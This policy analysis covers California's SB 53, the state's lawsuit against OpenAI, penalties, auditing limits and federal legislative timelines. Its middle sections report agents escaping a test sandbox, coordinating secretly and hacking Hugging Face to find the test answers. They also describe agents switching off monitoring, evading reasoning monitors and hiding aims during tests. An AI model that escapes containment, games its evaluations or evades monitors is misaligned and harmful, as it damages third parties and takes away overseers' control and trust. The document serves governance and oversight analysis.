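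The size of the fine is much less certain. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If switching off the classifiers counts as one violation because it was one decision, Northgate owes at most $1 million. If each customer counts as a separate violation, it could owe $200 million. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

### What counts as breaking your own framework

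That was an easy case because Northgate's promise was precise. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 is legally unclear, and the vague wording of the frameworks causes much of the trouble. Companies often promise to develop a safeguard, for instance, without specifying it. The burden on a prosecutor varies enormously with the wording:

| What the framework promises | What the state would have to prove |
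| --- | --- |
| To run a named classifier on every conversation | The classifier was off at least once |
| To use appropriate safeguards | The safeguards were inadequate by some standard the court has to find elsewhere |
| To consider pausing | Nobody at the company considered it |
| To keep protections as strong as competitors' | What competitors were doing, much of it in secret |

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. It told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work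 alone for long periods. It did not think this model had the second ability.

OpenAI may well have meant this, but the duty to follow a framework does little to constrain a company that can settle an ambiguity by explaining afterwards what it intended. Judges often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt when a statute imposes penalties. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a framework, which is neither a contract nor a statute. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence that directs courts to read a framework as a reasonable outsider would have read it on the day it was published.

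There is no sign that California took the Midas Project's complaint any further, so the question remains open.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 gave state officials a much more serious incident to investigate. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

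KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's account of the escape. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research computers until they found one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

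METR's independent investigation, published in August, described more organized behavior. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

All of this became public through the companies' own announcements, not through a reporting law. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July. According to the state, OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and realized what had happened only after hearing from Hugging Face.

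KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was injured and because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The second reason is slightly too broad. The exclusion covers deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A report might have been required if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, but a prosecutor would have to prove that deception to show that OpenAI should have reported the attack.

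### What California is suing over

State officials took four months after the public announcement to sue. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's ordered OpenAI to keep all its evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bonta announced an investigation in September, as Lecher reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

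The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, and neither is SB 53:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let its agents into other people's systems.
- Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that harms a whole community. California argues that the danger to everyone with an internet connection outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

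The state could still use SB 53 to support the first claim, because the word "unlawful" lets it use a breach of another statute as proof of an unfair practice. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its internal policies, which sounds a lot like the conduct SB 53 punishes. But neither the complaint's opening summary nor the press coverage of the two claims mentions SB 53.

The state has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused far less harm than that definition requires. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive people about anything that mattered to them. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI's framework was also vague about the kind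 of failure that occurred, describing its risk levels for loss of control as largely exploratory.

The most important allegation may be the number of incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that, by its own count, it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 cyberattacks. The number is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the count is right, California had to use a subpoena to learn about most of the incidents, even though it had a frontier safety law in force.

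California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, and that it answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, insiders and subpoenas, the state's two main ways of finding out about a breach, both worked badly.

OpenAI has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems hacked into places they should not have. This is a fair point about who should be sued, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable. The more often this happens across the industry, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI should have expected it.

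The nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017, a California appeals court ruled that lead paint in people's homes was a public nuisance and held paint manufacturers responsible. Four years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI will presumably argue that a series of break-ins at particular companies is not an injury to the public.

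The case also has a worrying side, because the complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to publish such things. A statute could counter this by requiring companies to report every loss of control, whether or not it causes injury, and by reducing the penalty for a company that reports promptly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require these reports but would not reduce the penalty.

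### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a broader case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

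Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits could not have used it directly. The Unfair Competition Law does let private parties sue, but only if they have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to fight the practice it is suing over, so the nonprofits could plausibly sue under this law. They could seek a court order to stop the practice and the return of money, but not civil penalties.

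The plaintiffs are asking a judge to decide that building these systems is unfair to the public even if each company follows its framework perfectly. Judges generally leave decisions of that size to legislatures, and an order halting a national industry would be extraordinary. The case seems much more likely to produce internal documents, if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them, than to halt the industry.

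### What a violation costs

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California requires to have a framework. The leading companies are far larger. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. That revenue is presumably higher now, so the last column of this table overstates how much a fine would hurt.

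| Penalty | $500 million in revenue | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million: one violation | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| $3 million: a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.015% |
| $365 million: $1 million a day for a year | 73% | 7.3% | 1.8% |

A company that earns $20 billion a year makes $1 million in about 26 minutes. Fines of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, which the company earns in less than a week. That total is also less than half a percent of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic has just raised by selling shares. Only the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, clearly counts each day as a separate violation.

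Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. In simple terms, the fine works if

probability of getting caught × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its sales. Waiting three months for a safeguard would cost it about $500 million. To deter the company from releasing the model without the safeguard, the fine would have to exceed $500 million if it were certain to get caught, and $1 billion if it had a 50 percent chance of getting caught. Three months of daily fines under the FRONTIER Act would come to about $92 million, so a company that considered only the fine would release the model.

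Besides fines, companies think about their reputation, their staff and future laws. But legislators who want the fine itself to matter should tie it to revenue or to the profit from the breach. They could also let the attorney general seek a court order, because a company that defies a judge faces escalating sanctions, which it cannot treat as a cost of doing business.

The penalties in California's lawsuit could be even smaller, depending on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counts misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against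 Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of separate violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth more than the penalties.

### Whether an auditor can tell if safeguards work

An auditor can check fairly reliably whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept the required records. Judging whether the safeguards would stop a catastrophe is much harder, but the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would have to do it.

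The best evidence so far is METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

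It is partly encouraging that a company let an outsider see embarrassing material and the outsider published a critical verdict. But METR's agreement depends on a limit that every new model weakens. By 9 November, less than three weeks later, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. If assessors take three months to judge whether a model's risk was low, the company will often have replaced that model before they finish.

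A bioweapons classifier is one of the easier safeguards to test, because an assessor can attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. If 300 attempts all fail, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 percent (a standard statistical rule divides three by the number of attempts). A 1 percent success rate is poor protection against a terrorist who can try a thousand times. Showing that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds would take about 300,000 failed attacks, and the result would hold only if the assessor's attacks resembled the ones that real attackers would invent.

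A deeper problem with tests for misalignment is that the model may know it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs of this than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This matters even for routine oversight, since many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, according to testimony to Congress from METR and others cited by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

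Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, turn this into a general argument. A behavioral test records what a model does, and a model that hides an unwanted aim during the test leaves the same record as a model with no such aim, so an assessor cannot tell them apart from the record. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because the model may use it during the test, but it cannot prove that the model has no hidden objective.

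Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden aim, and such models always behave well in tests. After a clean result, the chance that a given model has a hidden aim is still 5 percent, so the assessor has learned nothing. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity for signs of deception, could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If a probe did as well at picking out models with hidden aims, a clean result would reduce the chance from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent.

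That condition may well not hold, because the experiments sorted individual answers in situations that researchers had set up, which is easier than finding an aim that nobody knows about. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not ready to be relied on alone. They propose expanding the access that companies voluntarily give outside testers to include probes and comparisons of a model before and after training. Testers would then need access to a model's internals, which companies guard closely because they fear leaks.

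They also rate SB 53 among the worst cases of a law whose claims outsiders cannot check. This is a bit unfair, because the law requires companies to describe and summarize their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. The criticism applies better to the FRONTIER Act, under which an assessor would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a risk that current tests cannot measure.

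An auditor can often show that a company ignored a bad test result but can rarely show that a good result was wrong. Laws should therefore rely most on evidence that a company ignored bad results. For instance, they could require companies to keep every test result and make it a violation to release a model without resolving a bad one.

There are also very few people who can do this work. Seth and Sankarapu name four organizations that regularly test frontier models from outside: METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have each agreed to hire an auditor or evaluator by 31 December. Illinois will need auditors from 2028, and a federal law would also require licensed assessors for about five companies. Accounting and consulting firms will probably do much of the record-checking. They can hire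 engineers, but most of the experts they need either work for AI developers, which pay extremely well, or used to work for them and may still own shares.

### Consumer law and securities law

A company that breaks a promise made outside its legal framework may still be liable under other laws, which punish misleading the people who relied on the promise. These laws could cover voluntary RSPs, which the frontier statutes mostly don't cover.

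Consumer-protection law is the most developed of these routes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and every state can act against deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as one. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offense, but it can put the company under an order. Breaking that order can lead to large penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019. An AI developer that falsely claimed in public to monitor all its internal agents would be in a similar position to a company that lied about its privacy practices.

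States have been quicker than the FTC to use these laws against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The lawsuit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. By November at least eight states had cases against OpenAI over its chatbot. Most of these cases concern children, medical advice and violence, where a state can identify a customer who was hurt.

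Safety promises are harder to enforce under consumer law. A company can argue that a phrase like "committed to safety" is only advertising talk, or that no customer chose a chatbot because of how the company secured its research network. It can also escape punishment by dropping a promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing its promise to pause, so it would be difficult to argue that it deceived anyone from then on.

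Published policies may also help people who sue for negligence. Transformer pointed out that the policies create a public record of what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If Hugging Face sued over the break-in, for example, its lawyers could ask why OpenAI lacked a control that three of its competitors had promised to use.

Securities law became important on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Two rules matter most:

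- Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the documents for a share offering. If they contained an important false statement, or left out a fact needed to make a statement not misleading, investors who bought those shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.
- Rule 10b-5 covers everything a company tells investors, including later statements. Investors have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

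The potential damages are far larger than any fine in the frontier laws. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the prospectus had contained a false statement about safety, and the shares had fallen 10 percent below that price when the truth came out, investors could claim up to $8.30 a share, or about $8.1 billion. That is roughly 8,100 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. Investors would have little to claim at present, because the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price on 4 December.

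In a 10 November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that it met its threshold for automated AI research. Federal law protects many predictions by public companies from private lawsuits if they come with proper warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a strong reason to disclose the determination, and the share sale may have done more to make it public than any AI law did.

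The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an honestly held opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk by repeating "We believe the risk is low" to investors if it knew that its private evidence about monitoring was clearly worse than what it had published. In aviation, Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle federal charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

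But securities law protects investors, whose interests are not the same as the public's. If a company breaks a safety promise to release a profitable model early, its shares may rise, and shareholders who have made money have nothing to sue over. The company can also protect itself by warning in its filings that it may change its safety policies at any time. Like the frontier laws, securities law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less. It also gives them a strong reason to tell the truth about whatever they still promise, at least for Anthropic and other publicly traded developers. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly. The ban on fraud also covers private share sales, but there are fewer investors to bring a case and no daily share price to help measure how much they lost when the truth came out.

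## Whether binding rules can arrive in time

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, which would be quick for Congress. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until three months after OpenAI's target date, and the first report from a licensed assessor might not come until September 2029. The states have moved faster but require much less. Congress could remove much of the federal delay by cutting the waiting periods written into the bill.

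### How soon AI might take over its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The next goal is a system that, according to Fortune (2026), could also set its own research questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents did very little high-level planning and that a person had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March.

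Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The estimate is rough because it relies on internal records, such as Slack messages, and on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

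METR spent 11 weeks examining the same question at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main result was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

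Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development.

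METR's report was their biggest reason. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. This is evidence for shorter timelines, but also evidence that their model was not very good. Their forecasts had already moved a lot that year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

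In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. The same test makes sense for a law, because the forecasts change so much.

### Why the effects may come more slowly

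Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

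Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, so forecasts based on them will probably be too optimistic about messier work.

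If they are right about research, legislators may have several more years. Their argument about institutions gives less reason to wait, because many of the dangers a frontier safety law would address do not depend on society adopting AI. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not require any hospital or employer to reorganize its work around them.

Waiting for proof that research is speeding up uncontrollably would also be risky. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

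### How long the state laws took

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Framework duty starts | Introduction to signature | Signature to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Almost 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Early 2025 | July 2026 | January 2028 | About 17 months | 18 months |

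The Illinois figure of 17 months probably overstates how long the law took to pass. Much of the text comes from SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, so legislators probably added it to an older bill and passed it within about nine months. The California figure understates the time, because almost 23 months passed between February 2024, when Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and the date California had a frontier law in force.

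Once legislators had a text they could agree on, they needed about nine months to pass it. The waiting period after signing varied much more, from three to 18 months. The Illinois framework duty is nearly the same as California's, and the companies it covers will already have been following California's for two years when it starts, so they seem to have little need for such a long preparation period.

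The federal bill has not moved nearly as fast. In September, Representative Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", Saxena reported. By then 11 other bills from his AI package had been through committee, but none had reached the House floor. In early December, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

### What was binding at the end of 2025 and what is binding now

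| Duty on frontier developers | 31 December 2025 | 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | None in force | California |
| Report critical safety incidents | None in force | California |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | No frontier law in force | California |
| Hire an outside auditor | None | None in force; Illinois from 2028 |
| Let the government test a model before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
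| Meet an official standard for safeguards | None | None |
| Obey a government order to halt a dangerous model | No frontier law provides for one | No frontier law provides for one |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, so the 2025 column doesn't include it. There has been real progress in the year since then, but only in the first three rows.

### A calendar for the FRONTIER Act

Agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft rule. The White House also reviews important rules, once as a draft and again before the final version, and may take up to 90 days each time. Two full reviews would use up all 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows, leaving no time to write the rule or read the comments. Most rules then can't take effect for at least another 30 days.

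In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. The fastest took about a year. Agencies can move faster when Congress sets a deadline, but they often miss it. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but only after the government's cybersecurity agency issues a final rule. Congress gave the agency about three and a half years to issue the rule, and it missed the October 2025 deadline.

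The table applies the deadlines in the U.S. House text to a law signed on 1 July 2027. It assumes the first assessor gets a license three months after the licensing rules come out and submits its first report six months after a developer hires it, the longest gap the bill allows between reports.

| Step | Rules on time | Rules a year late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers start publishing a report with each new model | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
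| Minimum requirements for frameworks | 28 December 2027 | 28 December 2028 |
| Licensing rules for assessors | 28 December 2027 | 28 December 2028 |
| Large developers publish frameworks, hire auditors and register | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| First assessor gets a license | 28 March 2028 | 28 March 2029 |
| Very large developers must have hired an assessor | 28 March 2029 | 28 March 2030 |
| First assessor's report | 28 September 2029 | 28 September 2030 |

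Even if everyone meets every deadline, the first assessor would get its license only around OpenAI's target date. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher would exist before any of the framework duties applied.

If the agency were late, some duties would be weakened more than others. Companies would still have to publish a framework by 1 July 2028, because the statute itself requires it, but there would be no official minimum for what it must contain. The duty to hire an assessor would be affected more. Companies have a year to hire one, and that year begins only when the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take the work. If the Under Secretary never issued a license, companies would never have to hire an assessor.

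Incident reports could also be delayed. The Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the confidential channel that developers must use for their 72-hour reports. Until it opens, developers would have to report only incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and those reports go to a law enforcement agency. The Under Secretary's first summary of incidents for Congress is due on 1 January 2028, four days after the deadline for opening the channel, so it might contain no incidents.

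A lawsuit could cause further delay. If a judge suspended the licensing rule in February 2028 and a higher court restored it 18 months later, the first assessor's report might not arrive until the spring of 2031. Courts can act quickly when they suspect that an agency has exceeded its powers. On 5 November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested for it. An appeals court suspended the rule the next day. Another court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January.

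### Where Congress could save time

The simplest change would be to shorten the waiting periods. The bill gives companies a year to publish their first framework, but a company that becomes large enough after the law is well established gets only 90 days. If 90 days is enough for a newcomer, it should be enough for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have already published frameworks for California. Their federal frameworks would then be due on 29 September 2027. Giving the largest developers 90 days instead of a year to hire an assessor would bring the first report forward by nine months, to December 2028.

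Congress could go further and treat each company's California framework as its federal one from the day the president signs the bill. The US attorney general could then enforce the promises in those frameworks immediately. This would not make companies much safer at first, because the frameworks are often vague. Companies might also rush to weaken their frameworks before the law passed. Congress could discourage this by using the version each company had published on an earlier date, such as the day the bill was introduced.

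Congress could tell the Under Secretary to issue interim rules first and take comments afterwards. An agency can sometimes do this on its own if it has good cause, but judges interpret that exception narrowly, so it would be much safer for the statute to authorize it. Congress gave that authorization for the chemical plant security program that lapsed in 2023. President Bush signed the law in October 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security published its interim rule six months later.

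The department then had to review security plans from thousands of plants, and in 2013 the Government Accountability Office estimated that it might need another seven to nine years to finish. The assessor system could face a similar delay. There are far fewer frontier developers than plants, but each would be much harder to assess, and few people are qualified to do it. An interim rule saves time only if assessors are ready to apply for licenses, so the government would need to start recruiting and training them before the bill passed.

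Emergency powers could help soonest, because the Secretary of Commerce already has an office and staff and should be able to issue an order under section 8 of the bill without waiting for new rules. But the Secretary would have little information to act on in the first few months, because there would be no licensed assessors and no channel for incident reports. Congress could partly fix this by having developers send incident reports to an existing office, such as CAISI, until the new channel opened.

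Another way to gain time is to slow AI down. Phil Aroneanu, who directs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A partial pause may gain less time than it appears to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for that work fell by 59 percent in a week, but OpenAI's researchers made up for about 85 percent of the drop by moving to other models. A pause meant to give legislators time would therefore have to cover all of a company's research.

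### Laws written after a disaster

Congress can act within weeks of a shock, especially if a bill is ready. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and both chambers spent the following months on accounting reform. A Senate committee approved a strong bill on 18 June 2002. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an accounting fraud of almost $4 billion. On 30 July, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was based largely on the committee's bill.

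The Act made companies' managers and outside auditors assess internal financial controls, much as the FRONTIER Act would have auditors assess compliance with safety frameworks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected this to cost about $91,000 a year per company. In a survey of 217 mostly large companies, first-year costs averaged over $4 million. The SEC repeatedly postponed the audit requirement for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them from it in 2010. Most of the Act is still in force, though, so a law passed in a hurry can last if legislators have already argued over its text.

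The USA PATRIOT Act is a less encouraging example. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks and three days after the final bill was introduced. One section let the government demand "any tangible things" for terrorism investigations. The National Security Agency later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized this, and Congress ended the practice a few weeks later. Congress had given officials a broad power without settling its limits, and took more than 13 years to correct the mistake.

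An AI disaster would create similar pressure to give the government sweeping powers. Members of Congress who want a narrower law should hold hearings on one now. They should cover the safeguards for an order to halt a model, including a hearing for the developer, time limits and court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section could serve as a starting point.

Counting on a disaster to get a bill passed would be unwise. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026 and led to new bills, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December. An incident bad enough to make Congress pass a law in five weeks would probably have killed people or cost many billions of dollars. If the disaster were a loss of control over AI, Congress might not be able to legislate afterwards.

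### Whether early rules would set the wrong standards

The main objection to hurrying is that Congress may write today's mistakes into law. Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and think drastic measures designed to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity or the internet. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

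The objection seems strong against technical details, since the threshold of 10^26 operations is aging and Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of automated research. Banning some level of automated research by statute would be particularly risky while experts still disagree about how to measure it.

The objection is weaker against duties that would be useful whichever forecast is right. A company should report stolen model weights whether superhuman AI is one year away or 20. Keeping test results and protecting whistleblowers also make sense in either case. A mistaken emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire unless the Secretary acted again, whereas a bad threshold stays in force until someone changes it.

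The best candidate for an early rule may be a duty to report how much AI research AI is doing. No state law specifically requires this, and CSET found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI wants the government to make companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues also want better measurements of that progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

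Leading developers already collect such figures, so they could start reporting within 90 days of a law passing, before any agency had written detailed rules. The first reports would be hard to compare because each company would use its own methods. A regulator could standardize the methods later, as it learned which measurements were useful. Companies should also have to give the government unredacted versions of their reports, since METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful at Anthropic.
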